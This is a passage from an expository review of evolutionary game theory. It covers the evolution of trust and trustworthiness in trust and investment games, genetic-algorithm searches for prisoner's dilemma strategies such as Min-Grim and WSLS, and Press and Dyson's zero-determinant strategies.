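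Other double changes make trust rarer. A population with full trust can now lose both investing and trustworthiness in a single step. A population that is trustworthy but doesn't invest can switch directly to investing without being trustworthy, which skips full trust. If all three mutants are equally likely, the share of time with full trust falls from 1.2% to 0.3%. It stays at 1.2% if each mutation changes only one part of the strategy, so the drop comes from the double mutations and not from playing both roles.

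### When trustees hardly respond to payoffs

Lim also gave investors and trustees different population sizes, strengths of selection and mutation rates, though mutations were very rare. Investments tripled, and a player's fitness was 1 + βπ, where β is the strength of selection and π is the player's average payoff.

| Investors | Trustees | β for investors | β for trustees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
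| 50 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | In the most common combination, trustees return nothing |
| 50 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.005 | In the most common combination, investors hand over everything and trustees return nearly everything |
| 250 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Several combinations are common, including full investment with medium to high returns |
| 25 | 250 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Trustees return less than with 50 players in each role |

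Tenfold differences in mutation rates had little effect. They also make little difference in the four-state cycle above, where full trust takes up 0.8% to 1.3% of the time whichever role mutates more often.

When selection is weak, the results depend on the selection strength β multiplied by the number of players, so changing either one has the same effect. If this product is small for trustees, their behaviour changes mostly by chance. Investors, who respond more strongly to payoffs, invest when trustees happen to be trustworthy and stop when they are not. In the four-state cycle, if trustees ignored payoffs completely, full trust would occur 49% of the time.

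So selection never favours trustworthiness here, but is too weak to remove it. Assuming weaker selection on trustees is demanding, because they have more at stake than investors. A trustee gains $15 by being untrustworthy, while an investor gains $5 from a good investment and loses $10 on a bad one. Even with weaker selection on trustees, the most common combination took up only about 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.8% if all 121 combinations had been equally common.

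### Many investors and many trustees

Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki extended the trust game to larger groups in *The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics*. Each player is an investor, a trustworthy trustee or an untrustworthy trustee, and can switch to either of the other roles by imitation. The trustees divide the investments equally. In one example, trustworthy trustees return six times what they received and keep the same amount, while untrustworthy ones keep eight times what they received.

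The group earns most when one player is a trustworthy trustee and everyone else invests. Abbass and colleagues call this optimum a "needle in a haystack", because investors died out whenever the starting population included any untrustworthy trustees. Even a population that started at this optimum would leave it, because the only trustee could earn a third more by becoming untrustworthy. Without any untrustworthy players, the population still settles at about 45% investors and 55% trustees, which yields less than half the maximum payoff.

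Abbass and colleagues suggested studying the fitness landscape of the trust game to learn how hard it is to discover new strategies, especially mixed ones. Lim and Masuda (2023) point out in *To Trust or Not to Trust* that Abbass and colleagues' own model isn't well suited to this. Its investors can't refuse to invest, and they can become trustees by copying them. The population ends up with only trustees, so nobody can play the game.

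Lim and Masuda therefore kept the roles separate and let investors keep their money. They also let each additional investment add more or less value than the one before. Such variation can be enough for cooperation to evolve in a public goods game, but in their trust game every path still ended with nobody investing. *To Be a Truster or Not to Be* (Lim and Masuda, 2024) found the same when everyone played both roles in a large population without network structure.

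### Trust among neighbours

Kumar, Capraro and Perc, in *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, tested whether trust does better when players interact only with neighbours, as cooperation often does in the prisoner's dilemma. Players were randomly assigned the role of investor or trustee in each game, and they tended to copy others with higher payoffs. Without a network, in a population of 500 where trustworthy players returned half the money, investing disappeared after about 40 rounds of updating. Averaged over 5,000 runs, about 15% of the remaining players were trustworthy. This is close to the 13% that the equations above give if half the players invest and half are trustworthy at the start.

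The results were almost the same on square, triangular and hexagonal grids and on random networks. Trust survived mainly on scale-free networks, where a few players have many links, and only when players compared total payoffs instead of payoffs per link. When investors could risk only a tenth of their money and trustworthy trustees returned 30% of the tripled amount, about 15% of players both invested and were trustworthy.

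Investors lost out even with these trustworthy trustees, because they got back only 90% of what they had handed over. The stakes were so small that a player's number of links probably affected their total payoff more than their strategy did, so others may have copied well-connected players whether or not those players invested.

Wang and colleagues found more trust on a square grid when they gave each player a fixed role. Investors and trustees alternated like the colours on a chessboard. Each player played with its four adjacent neighbours, who had the other role, and copied its diagonal neighbours, who had the same role. In simulations with at least 90,000 players, trust survived when trustees returned 40% of the tripled money, but not when they returned 20% or 60%.

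At 40%, trust spreads in two steps. A trustworthy trustee surrounded by investors earns 1.8 units per game, while an untrustworthy trustee whose neighbours don't invest earns nothing and may copy the trustworthy one. Investors near the new trustworthy trustee then earn more than people who keep their money, so investing spreads too. This can't happen in a population without a grid, because all trustees are equally likely to receive an investment.

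*Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why large returns fail to promote trust. Suppose one of an investor's four trustees becomes untrustworthy. The other three still return 9r in total, while keeping the money in all four games would earn 4. If r is above 4/9, the investor keeps investing, and the untrustworthy trustee keeps profiting and attracting imitators. Investors need to stop early enough to make untrustworthiness unprofitable, but a return of one half is already high enough to keep them investing.

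Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Kumar and colleagues' to the fixed roles, but playing both roles doesn't always prevent trust on a grid. In Lim and Masuda's 2024 study, 1,024 players took both roles in group games, and trust could survive on a square grid if it created enough value. When each additional investment was worth more than the last, trust spread more easily on the grid but less easily on networks with a few very well-connected players.

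On those networks, trust survived under a wider range of conditions when the best-connected quarter of players began as trustworthy investors. Starting them as trustworthy players who didn't invest helped about as much. This fits the idea that trustworthiness has to become common before investing can spread.

### Rewards for trustworthy trustees

Suppose an institution pays every trustworthy trustee $7.50, whether or not anyone invests. When nobody invests, trustworthiness is then an advantage instead of neutral, so selection moves the population towards the two-thirds threshold. Trustworthy trustees earn more than untrustworthy ones as long as 15x is less than 7.50, which means as long as fewer than half the investors invest.

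Lim and Masuda (2023) showed that a population with a reward like this circles forever around the point where both roles are in balance. Here, half the investors invest and two-thirds of trustees are trustworthy at that point, and these are also the averages over each cycle. A larger reward raises average investing but leaves average trustworthiness at two-thirds, until the reward exceeds $15 and everyone becomes trusting and trustworthy.

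If each additional investment adds less value than the last, the cycles die down and the population settles at the balance point. If each adds more than the last, the cycles grow until the population passes close to all four states in the table above. Full trust in this second case requires a larger reward, because untrustworthy trustees have more to keep.

Rewarding investors works less well than rewarding trustees. Paying investors more than $10 makes them all invest even if no trustee is trustworthy, and no trustee stays trustworthy without a reward.

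Zhang and colleagues instead let investors pay for the rewards themselves. This has no lasting effect in large populations without a grid, because trustees receive nothing extra when nobody invests, and investors who pay for rewards always earn less than those who invest without paying.

On a grid, such rewards can work if trustees return more than a third of the money and the reward exceeds what they give back. With a reward of 10 units that cost the investor only 0.1, people who kept their money disappeared once trustees returned more than about 74%. But raising the reward further could reduce trust again. Cheaper rewards weren't always better either, because a higher cost sometimes helped the investors who paid it stay together in clusters.

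*An Evolutionary Game Model with Punishment and Protection to Promote Trust* reports that McNamara and colleagues showed that trust and trustworthiness can also benefit when investors can pay to learn how trustees behaved in the past.

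## Evolving strategies for repeated trust games

If the same investor and trustee keep meeting, the investor can respond to a low return by investing nothing in later rounds. In *The Evolution of Cooperative Strategies for Asymmetric Social Interactions*, Rieskamp and Todd (2006) tested whether evolution finds strategies that use this threat.

### The repeated investment game

In every round, both players receive 10 units. The investor gives the trustee any percentage of theirs, the amount triples, and the trustee returns any percentage of the tripled amount. Another round follows with probability 0.99, so a game lasts 100 rounds on average. If the investor gives everything, the players end the round with a combined 40 units, the maximum. Rieskamp and Todd call this efficient. The trustee's decision affects only how the players divide the 40 units. If the investor gives nothing, each player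 ends the round with 10.

The strategies were finite automata. Because investments and returns can take many values, each automaton also had an aspiration level, a percentage that separated high moves by the other player from low ones. For instance, an investor with an aspiration level of 34% went to one state after a return of at least 34% and to another after a lower return.

A genetic algorithm, a computer search modelled on natural selection, produced new strategies:

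1. Each of 100 agents started with two random automata, one for each role. Automata had at most two states, and investments and returns were multiples of 10%.
2. Each agent played 50 games in each role against randomly chosen opponents. Its fitness was its average payoff per round.
3. The program drew 100 groups of six agents and copied the fittest agent of each group into the next generation.
4. It then paired the automata at random. With probability 0.8, a pair swapped a section of their code, which computer scientists call crossover.
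5. Finally, mutation struck at least one element in a third of the automata. Aspiration levels changed in small steps, but moves and transitions could take any permitted value.

Every ten generations, the program replaced each automaton with the smallest one that behaved identically. After 1,000 generations, it continued for another 200 with selection alone, to remove recent mutants that did badly. Rieskamp and Todd repeated this 100 times, and did the same for a prisoner's dilemma with T = 40, R = 20, P = 10 and S = 0.

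### Long waits and sudden switches

In the investment game, populations quickly reached a state where investors never invested and trustees never returned anything. They often stayed there for hundreds of generations before suddenly switching to full investment, and they could also switch back. In one run, both roles earned about 10 for the first 450 generations, after which investors earned about 12 and trustees about 28.

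After 1,000 generations, 19 of the 100 runs were efficient and 81 had no investment. In a single run of 100,000 generations, 28.7% of the sampled generations were efficient. In the prisoner's dilemma, all 100 runs ended in universal defection, and a run of 100,000 generations produced no cooperation.

In all 19 efficient runs, most investors used a strategy called Min-Grim. It invests everything until one return falls below its aspiration level, which averaged 33%, and then never invests again. In 14 of these runs, it was paired with Min-Return, a trustee strategy that always returns 40%. In the other five, the trustee strategies were slightly more complicated but also returned 40% of any substantial investment.

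Min-Grim makes it much easier for investing to start. Suppose a share m of trustees return 40% and the rest return nothing. An investor who always invests earns 12m on average, so investing beats keeping the 10 units only if m is above 83%. A Min-Grim investor loses 10 units only once to a trustee who returns nothing, or 0.1 per round over 100 rounds, so they earn 12m + 9.9(1 − m) on average. This is more than 10 when m is above 1/21, or about 5%.

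Trustees who return 40% also benefit, earning 28 from a Min-Grim investor, while those who return nothing earn 10.3. Once enough investors use Min-Grim, selection favours trustworthiness, which never happens in the single game.

The switch back probably begins with a neutral mutation. When every trustee returns 40%, investors who always invest earn the same 12 as Min-Grim and can become more common by chance. If they reach about 60% of investors, trustees who return nothing earn more than 28.

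### Why the investor never forgives

Rieskamp and Todd also compared six investor strategies and five trustee strategies by calculation. The table shows some of the average payoffs per round, with the investor's first. The minimal return here is 34%, because this part of the study allowed whole percentages.

| Investor | Trustee returns nothing | Trustee returns 34% | Trustee returns 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
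| Never invests | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Always invests everything | 0 and 40 | 10.2 and 29.8 | 20.1 and 19.9 |
| Punish-Once (skips one round after a return below 34%) | 5 and 25 | 10.2 and 29.8 | 20.1 and 19.9 |
| Min-Grim (stops for good after a return below 34%) | 9.9 and 10.3 | 10.2 and 29.8 | 20.1 and 19.9 |
| Fair-Grim (stops for good after a return below 67%) | 9.9 and 10.3 | 10.0 and 10.2 | 20.1 and 19.9 |

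Punish-Once and Min-Grim earn the same from trustees who return enough. Their earnings differ only against trustees who return nothing, where forgiving reduces the investor's income by almost half.

None of the 30 possible pairs of strategies is evolutionarily stable. But if players choose a random strategy by accident in 1% of games, the only stable pair is Min-Grim with Min-Return. Such accidents keep a few exploitative trustees around, which gives Min-Grim an advantage over more forgiving investors.

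These are errors in choosing a strategy. Players never make a wrong move during a game, so Min-Grim's main weakness doesn't show. If a trustee returned nothing by mistake in 1% of rounds, Min-Grim would invest in only about 50 of 100 rounds on average. An investor who stopped only after two low returns in a row would invest in about 99.

Rieskamp and Todd attribute the harshness to the players' unequal roles. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who has defected can make amends by cooperating first, but a trustee who has returned too little can't, because returning money requires an investment. Only the injured investor can restart cooperation, by risking another loss.

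### Why the trustee gets most of the gain

Full investment creates 20 extra units per round. In the evolved populations, the investor got 2 of them and the trustee got 18. The investor needs 10 units back to break even, a third of the 30 that the trustee receives. Because returns come in steps of 10%, the smallest profitable return is 40%, or 12 units.

A fairer division would also be an equilibrium. If all investors use Fair-Grim and all trustees return 67%, a trustee who returns less loses the investor for good. But a Min-Grim investor earns as much as the others, because every trustee returns enough to satisfy both strategies. Min-Grim is therefore a neutral mutant, like ALLC among TFT players, and can spread by chance. Once about half the investors accept low returns, a trustee who returns 34% earns more than one who returns 67%, even though the Fair-Grim investors leave.

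Lenient investors resemble ALLC only up to this point. Defectors hurt ALLC more than TFT, so their arrival favours TFT again. When trustees who return little appear, lenient investors earn 10.2 from them and strict investors earn about 10, so selection now favours leniency.

Rieskamp and Todd compare high returns to a common good, which investors could preserve if they all refused low ones. But each investor does better by accepting a small profit than by refusing it. A single mutant with a fairer strategy can't correct the unequal division either, because an investor who demands more earns 10 instead of 12, and a trustee who gives 67% earns about 20 instead of 28.

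### How people divide the money

Rieskamp and Gigerenzer had people play a repeated investment game in the laboratory (Todd, Rieskamp and Gigerenzer 2008, *Social Heuristics*). After each round, another followed with probability 87.5%, so games lasted eight rounds on average. Investors handed over everything in 47% of rounds. The most common outcome, an equal split, occurred in only 19% of rounds.

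According to Rieskamp and Todd, the two players together earned 34 of the possible 40 units per round, about 15 for investors and 19 for trustees. Trustees also earned more in the simulations, but the gap there was much larger, with 12 units for investors and 28 for trustees.

The best simple model of the investors, Moderately-Grim, resembles what evolved. It starts by investing everything, treats a return below 34% as exploitation and eventually stops investing for good in response. Unlike Min-Grim, it allows an occasional low return after the first round and stops only after two in a row. It correctly predicted 65% of investors' decisions in data not used to build it.

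Human trustees matched the evolved strategies less well. The best model of their behavior returned 70% of any investment above a low minimum, and it predicted only 52% of their decisions. Evolved trustees returned 40%. People probably brought ideas of fairness from outside the laboratory, and the simulations include nothing similar.

### More states and equal roles

Two states may have been too few for better strategies, so Rieskamp and Todd repeated the simulations with up to four. In a third study they returned to two states and made the investment game more like the prisoner's dilemma. They first had both players choose at the same time. The investor could invest everything or nothing, and the trustee could return either enough for a 12–28 split or nothing. They then also changed the payoffs when the investor doesn't invest but the trustee chooses to return money, from 10 each to 40 for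 the investor and 0 for the trustee. This gives the payoffs the same ranking as in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Game | Maximum states | Efficient or nearly efficient runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment game | 2 | 19 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0 |
| Investment game | 4 | 29 (23 efficient, 6 nearly) |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 26 (all nearly efficient) |
| Investment game, simultaneous yes-or-no choices | 2 | 14 |
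| The same with symmetric payoffs | 2 | 0 |

Extra states hardly changed the results of the investment game. Investors in all 23 efficient runs still used Min-Grim, and the split was still 12 to 28. In the six nearly efficient runs, investors earned 12 and trustees 21.

The results for the prisoner's dilemma changed a great deal. The 26 cooperative runs produced 18 different strategies, none of them TFT. Sixteen of the 18 open with defection, and seven keep defecting for as long as the other player cooperates, which exploits unconditional cooperators. The most common strategy, Cautious TFT, opens with defection, answers cooperation with cooperation, and tries cooperating after at most four defections by the other player. If two such players defect for four rounds and then cooperate to the end, each averages 19.6, close to the maximum of 20.

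Rieskamp and Todd conclude from the third study that the unequal payoffs, not the order of moves, distinguish the investment game. The drop from 14 efficient runs to none supports this. They also write that symmetric payoffs let cooperation re-emerge by giving the trustee a way to make amends, but all 100 symmetric runs ended without cooperation, which contradicts that claim.

### Why no run found tit for tat

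TFT needs only two states, and the payoffs seem to favour it. Two TFT players average 20 each per round. Against a defector, a TFT player averages 9.9 and the defector 10.3, while two defectors get 10 each. By the earlier threshold method, TFT earns more than ALLD once its share exceeds 1/98, or about 1%. This assumes that every round an agent plays counts equally towards its fitness. If every game counts equally instead, however short it is, TFT's first-round loss to a defector weighs more and the threshold is about 5%.

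García and van Veelen's automata did escape from universal defection, so using automata is not in itself the obstacle. Rieskamp and Todd didn't test what the obstacle was, so the explanations below are inferences from their design.

Selection in groups of six is one candidate. An agent fitter than a fraction u of the others leaves about 6u⁵ copies, so the best agent leaves six and the median agent 0.19. Only rank matters, so a tiny disadvantage is enough to make a lone TFT player among 99 defectors rank last and leave no copies. In the Moran process described earlier, by contrast, such a player took over 4.7% of the time. But two TFT players who appear together can spread under selection in groups, because if they happen to meet, each averages about 10.1 and beats every defector.

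Crossover can break up a working strategy. In the notation introduced earlier, TFT can be written as [C, 0, 1], [D, 0, 1] and a version of ALLD as [D, 0, 0], [D, 0, 1]. Swapping only their first moves produces [D, 0, 1], [D, 0, 1], which always defects, and [C, 0, 0], [D, 0, 1], which always cooperates.

The high mutation rate probably matters most, because it creates unconditional cooperators. One changed move turns a one-state defector into ALLC. At Rieskamp and Todd's mutation rates, this should happen to roughly 5% of defectors' offspring each generation. A defector earns 40 from each such mutant, while a TFT player earns only 20. With 5% ALLC in the population, TFT must make up about 11% of the population to get ahead of ALLD, rather than 1%.

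The same reasoning fits the other two-state results. The next table shows what a player who never cooperates or invests gets from a partner who always cooperates or returns, compared with what a conditional cooperator gets.

| Game, two states | Never cooperates or invests | Conditional cooperator | Efficient runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Investment game | 10 | 12 or more | 19 |
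| Investment game, simultaneous yes-or-no choices | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| The same with symmetric payoffs | 40 | 12 | 0 |

In the ordinary investment game, an investor can profit from a generous trustee only by investing. Mutations that produce generous trustees therefore help Min-Grim get started, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma mutations that produce generous players help defectors. In the symmetric version, non-investors can earn 40 from generous trustees, and efficient outcomes disappear. This version also removes the neutrality that lets trustworthiness drift upwards when nobody invests.

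With four states, players can take 40 from unconditional cooperators and still cooperate with one another. That would explain why so many of the evolved strategies open with defection. Rieskamp and Todd likewise suggest that TFT failed partly because it can't exploit naive cooperators. But having four states also changes the supply of mutants, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of exploitation.

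Reducing automata to their smallest form may also have slowed the search, because it removed extra states that don't affect behavior but can bring a defector closer to TFT.

A simple experiment could separate these possibilities by starting runs with 20 TFT players among 80 defectors. If defection still won, the algorithm would be destroying TFT. If TFT took over, the original runs failed because too few TFT players ever appeared together.

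### When the strategies are there from the start

Bicchieri and colleagues simulated the trust game in a similar way, starting with a fixed list of strategies and changing only how common each one was. Trustees return half or nothing. Each player has a plan for both roles, and a coin toss decides which role they play.

In the first case, players could use only unconditional plans, which fixed in advance whether they would invest and whether they would return half. Starting from equal shares of the four combinations, 88% of players ended up neither investing nor returning anything. The remaining 12% never invested but would have returned half. Repetition can't help here because nobody responds to what the other player did.

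They then added two conditional strategies for each role, which gives 16 combinations.

| Investor | Trustee |
|---|---|
| Always invest | Always return half |
| Never invest | Never return anything |
| Grim: invest until the trustee keeps everything, then never again | Grim: return half until the investor withholds, then never again |
| Hopeful: after being cheated, withhold for one round and try again; stop for good if cheated again | Selfish: keep everything until the investor withholds, then return half from then on |

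Games had a fixed length of between one and 30 rounds. When all strategies started with equal shares of the population, trust failed in games of one or two rounds and took over in games of three. In longer games, about 60% of players ended up as Hopeful investors, 30% as Grim investors and 10% as unconditional investors, and all of them returned half as trustees. When players who neither invested nor returned anything dominated at the start, trust took over in games of ten rounds or more.

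The turning point follows from the payoffs. Take the investor's stake as 1. Over r rounds, keeping the money earns r. A Grim investor earns 1.5r from a trustee who returns half and r − 1 from one who never does. If a share y of trustees return half, Grim does better when

y > 2/(r + 2).

In a one-round game, a Grim investor breaks even if two-thirds of trustees return money. The required share falls to 50% for two rounds, 40% for three and 17% for ten. It would be 2% for 100 rounds, the average length in Rieskamp and Todd's simulations. In the equal starting mix, half the trustees return money to a Grim investor, so Grim breaks even at two rounds and gains at three or more.

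Once there are reasonable numbers of conditional investors, selection can establish trust even in short games. In Rieskamp and Todd's simulations, most populations had no investment after 1,000 generations, even though the games were far longer. Much of the difficulty there must come from producing a suitable investor and keeping it in the population long enough to spread. Bicchieri and colleagues say that they don't consider new strategies.

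Their version with random noise doesn't introduce new strategies either. In each generation, it adds a random amount averaging 0.8% of the population to every strategy's share, so no strategy can die out. With 16 strategies, about 11% of the population comes from these additions, and a quarter of that consists of Grim investors.

The outcome also depends on which conditional strategies are included. In games with noise, Bicchieri and colleagues added one conditional combination of investor and trustee strategies at a time to the four unconditional ones. When they added Grim for both roles, it reached 66% of the population in games of more than three rounds, and unconditional trusters who return half made up another 23%. When they added Grim investors who are Selfish trustees, half the population ended up never investing. A Selfish trustee starts returning money only after the investor has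 stopped investing and then invests again, but a Grim investor who stops never resumes. This result conflicts with their conclusion that trust emerges whatever methods the conditional strategies use.

The design also fixed an even division of the money, so no trustee could undercut the others by returning a little less, as trustees did in Rieskamp and Todd's populations.

### Trust as less checking

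An investor in these games sees how much comes back without having to check. In practice, finding out whether a partner has cooperated can take time and effort, as when a buyer has to check whether goods are genuine. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as checking a partner less often. This separates trust from cooperation, since a player can cooperate while still checking every move.

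Their players meet in repeated symmetric games, including the prisoner's dilemma. TFT pays a cost in every round to learn what the other player did. ALLC and ALLD never pay it. Two further strategies involve trust:

- Trust-based cooperation starts like TFT. Once the partner's observed cooperative moves outnumber defections by a threshold of three, it cooperates and checks in only a quarter of rounds. If a check reveals a defection, it plays TFT for the rest of the game.
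- Trust-based defection cooperates until the partner starts to trust it, and then always defects.

The populations had 100 players, rare mutations and games of 50 rounds on average. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −1 and a checking cost of 0.25, two TFT players average 0.75 per round and two trusting players average 0.93. A trust-based defector can defect about four times before a trusting player checks, and averages only 0.2 against that player.

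Checking less often can hurt trusting players. If they check in only 4% of rounds, two of them average 0.98 against each other, but a trust-based defector now averages 0.90 against them. This fits Perret and colleagues' finding that such rare checking lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but raised it in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, where players gain less by exploiting a partner.

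In the prisoner's dilemma, trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy at intermediate checking costs, and ALLD was the most common at high costs. Adding both trust strategies raised cooperation at every cost tested, even though one is designed to exploit the other. In the stag hunt, trust evolved but hardly affected cooperation unless players made mistakes, because ALLC players did well without checking anyone.

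Trust was more useful when players made mistakes, because a trusting player misses most accidental defections, while a TFT player sees every one and retaliates. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust raised cooperation most when players made the wrong move 2–3% of the time. Missing some defections thus has an effect similar to forgiving them, which Min-Grim does not do.

Checking costs also make it harder for cooperation to start. A conditional cooperator keeps checking even a partner who always defects, and each check lowers its payoff. With the payoffs above, TFT would need about 2% of the population to outperform ALLD if checking were free, but needs about 28% when checking costs 0.25. Trust-based cooperation needs about 23%. Selection in the model is weak, so a single trusting mutant among defectors still has about a 1.2% chance of taking over, slightly above the 1% for a neutral mutant.

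Perret and colleagues, like Bicchieri and colleagues, supply the strategies in advance. A mutant is equally likely to have any of the other four strategies, so a defector's mutant has a one in four chance of being a trusting player with a sensible threshold and checking rate. The threshold and checking rate cannot evolve in the model, which Perret and colleagues name as a limitation.

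## New strategies found by computer search

Bicchieri, Perret and their colleagues chose every strategy before their simulations began. A computer search can also find strategies that nobody has thought of, if the set of possible strategies is large enough. The strategies it finds depend partly on whether the candidates play against fixed opponents or one another.

### Axelrod's genetic algorithm

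Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, searched among deterministic strategies that remember three rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4³ = 64 histories, and a strategy needs one gene for each, either C (cooperate) or D (defect). Six more genes describe three imaginary rounds before the game, which determine the opening moves. The 70 genes have 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, combinations. A run of 50 generations with 20 players could try only about 1,000 of them.

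Axelrod first had the players face eight fixed opponents from his second tournament, which he chose because a strategy's scores against them explained 98% of the variation in tournament scores. Each game lasted 151 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Players with higher scores had more offspring. Each offspring combined the genes of two parents and had half a mutation on average.

All 40 runs began with random genes. In most of them, the median player scored about as well as TFT, and the evolved strategies made the same choice as TFT 95% of the time. In 11 runs, the median player scored at least 450 points, substantially more than TFT's 428. Players in these populations used a method that none of the tournament's entrants had found: they defected in the first round and sometimes in the second, then used the opponent's reply to work out whether they could exploit it. If they couldn't, they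 usually restored cooperation. They exploited one of the eight opponents and cooperated a little less with two others.

The other 29 runs stopped at a local peak. A TFT-like player needs few mutations to defect at the start, but this lowers its score unless it also has the right responses to what happens next. Giving each offspring two parents seems to have helped, because only 5 of 40 runs with a single parent found the better strategies, though the difference is only just statistically significant.

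Axelrod warned that these strategies were specialised. In a real population, the opponent they exploit would become rarer, and their advantage would shrink. He therefore ran the algorithm ten more times with the 20 players facing one another. Cooperation fell at first, because few players responded to it and defecting against the rest scored highest. After ten or twenty generations, players who returned cooperation began to do well with one another, and average scores rose. Like other runs that start from random strategies, these don't test whether a population can escape universal defection.

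### Lindgren's growing genomes

In Kristian Lindgren's 1991 model, memory could grow, whereas Axelrod's players all had the same amount. The 1,000 players were initially split equally among ALLD, ALLC, TFT and reverse TFT. Games never ended, the payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and players made the wrong move 1% of the time.

A genome listed one reply for each history that a player could remember. A mutation could change one reply, cut the genome in half or double it. Doubling added one more move to the player's memory, but the new half was a copy of the old one, so the player behaved as before. Doubling was therefore a neutral mutation, and later mutations could make the two halves differ.

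The next table shows one possible route from TFT to WSLS. In each row, a single mutant enters a population that plays the previous strategy. The payoffs are averages per round.

| Mutation | After both defected | After own D, other's C | After own C, other's D | After both cooperated | Mutant earns | Residents earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT's genome doubles | D | C | D | C | 2.25 | 2.25 |
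| The first reply changes | C | C | D | C | 2.65 | 2.25 |
| The second reply changes, which gives WSLS | C | D | D | C | 2.97 | 2.74 |

Selection favours both remaining steps once the neutral doubling has spread. The route requires the doubling because WSLS depends on the player's own last move.

WSLS evolved in Lindgren's model. Two years later, Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reported WSLS's "unexpected success" in simulations with probabilistic strategies. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had already described the same rule in 1965 and called it "simpleton", so the simulations revealed how good a known strategy was.

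With these payoffs, WSLS is vulnerable to defectors. A defector playing against WSLS gets 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 3, the same as from mutual cooperation. If players make mistakes 1% of the time, a lone defector among WSLS players averages 2.99, while the residents average 2.95.

Strategies with longer memories solved this problem. The strategy that dominated at the end of Lindgren's best-known run remembered both players' moves in the last two rounds. If one of two such players defects, both defect for the next two rounds and then cooperate again. A player who defects on purpose therefore earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over three rounds, instead of the 9 it would earn by cooperating. In 1986 the economist Dilip Abreu had analysed similar short punishments among competing firms, but this one evolved in Lindgren's simulation through mutation and selection.

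Long stable periods alternated with short upheavals in which many strategies died out. The first stable population was a mixture of TFT and reverse TFT. Each earns 2.25 per round against itself and against the other, so selection favours neither. If reverse TFT makes up between about 25% and 31% of the mixture, neither ALLC nor ALLD can invade. Such a population can persist until a strategy with a longer genome evolves the replies it needs to invade.

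Thirty years later, the economist W. Brian Arthur wrote in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications* that he still found the paper striking because its simple setup had such rich implications. Lindgren's later chapter, *Evolutionary dynamics in game-theoretic models*, reported that evolving automata also produced a very robust strategy that corrected mistakes. Mistakes don't always help the search, though. *A simple model of cognitive processing in repeated games*, in which strategies also grow more complex by mutation, found that mistakes made it harder for mutations to produce players who cooperate without being exploited, and harder for exploitable strategies to enter the population.

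Lawrence Fogel began evolving automata in the 1960s, long before his son David applied the method to the prisoner's dilemma. In *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines*, Kuan and Salecha (2020) evolved automata that move between states at random. They used populations of 20 and ran each of nine selection schemes 30 times. Cooperation emerged consistently in the four schemes where only the highest scorers survived and offspring or parents were not chosen purely by chance at both stages. It did not become dominant when survival was random.

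The cooperative players used trigger strategies, which punish a defection by defecting, so searching this larger space found a familiar kind of strategy. Kuan and Salecha describe the resulting populations as evolutionarily stable, but runs of 1,000 generations are too short to rule out the slow cycles described earlier.

### What zero-determinant strategies do

In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a memory-one player can force a fixed relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. They called strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies. Press and Dyson found this property mathematically, although researchers had been simulating the repeated prisoner's dilemma for decades.

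A short derivation starts from how often a player cooperates. In an endless game, the share of rounds in which the player cooperates is the same whether we count this round or the next one. With the notation used earlier for outcomes and probabilities, this means

vCC + vCD = pCC·vCC + pCD·vCD + pDC·vDC + pDD·vDD.

Moving everything to one side gives

(pCC − 1)vCC + (pCD − 1)vCD + pDC·vDC + pDD·vDD = 0.

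The opponent's strategy affects the four shares, but this equation holds for every opponent. The player can choose the four numbers that multiply the shares. If the player makes each number proportional to the player's payoff minus twice the opponent's in the corresponding outcome, the player's average payoff will be twice the opponent's.

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the player's payoff minus twice the opponent's is −2 after mutual cooperation, −7 when only the player cooperates, 5 when only the opponent does, and 0 after mutual defection. Multiplying these by 0.1 and adding 1 to the first two gives the strategy (0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0). A player using it always earns twice as much as the opponent. Press and Dyson called this extortion, because opponents can raise their payoff only by raising the extortioner's twice as much.

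The same method also produces generous strategies. With the strategy (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.2), for example, the player's payoff falls short of the 2 points for mutual cooperation by twice as much as the opponent's does. The equalizers described earlier, which give every opponent the same payoff, are also zero-determinant strategies.

The next table gives average payoffs per round, with the player on the left first.

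| Player | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against the extortioner | Against the generous player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner (0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0) | 2.29 and 1.14 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1.33 and 0.67 |
| Generous player (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.2) | 2 and 2 | −0.29 and 0.86 | 0.67 and 1.33 | 2 and 2 |

### Why simulations had not revealed them

Evolution could easily have reached zero-determinant strategies. In the endless donation game, every reactive strategy is one. TFT, for example, forces equal payoffs. A player who returns cooperation with probability 5/7 and never cooperates after a defection is an extortioner who earns twice as much as any opponent. Simulations of reactive strategies in this game were therefore already simulations of zero-determinant strategies. A randomly drawn memory-one strategy is almost never exactly zero-determinant, but strategies close to zero-determinant ones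 have nearly the same effect.

Selection removes extortion. Two extortioners earn nothing from each other, so an ALLC player, who earns 1.14 against them, can invade. Small mutations also lead away from extortion. In a population that cooperates with probability 5/7 after cooperation and 0 after defection, the selection gradient favours forgiving some defections. García and van Veelen cite 2013 work by Hilbe and colleagues, which found that extortion can help cooperation get started but is never a stable outcome of evolution.

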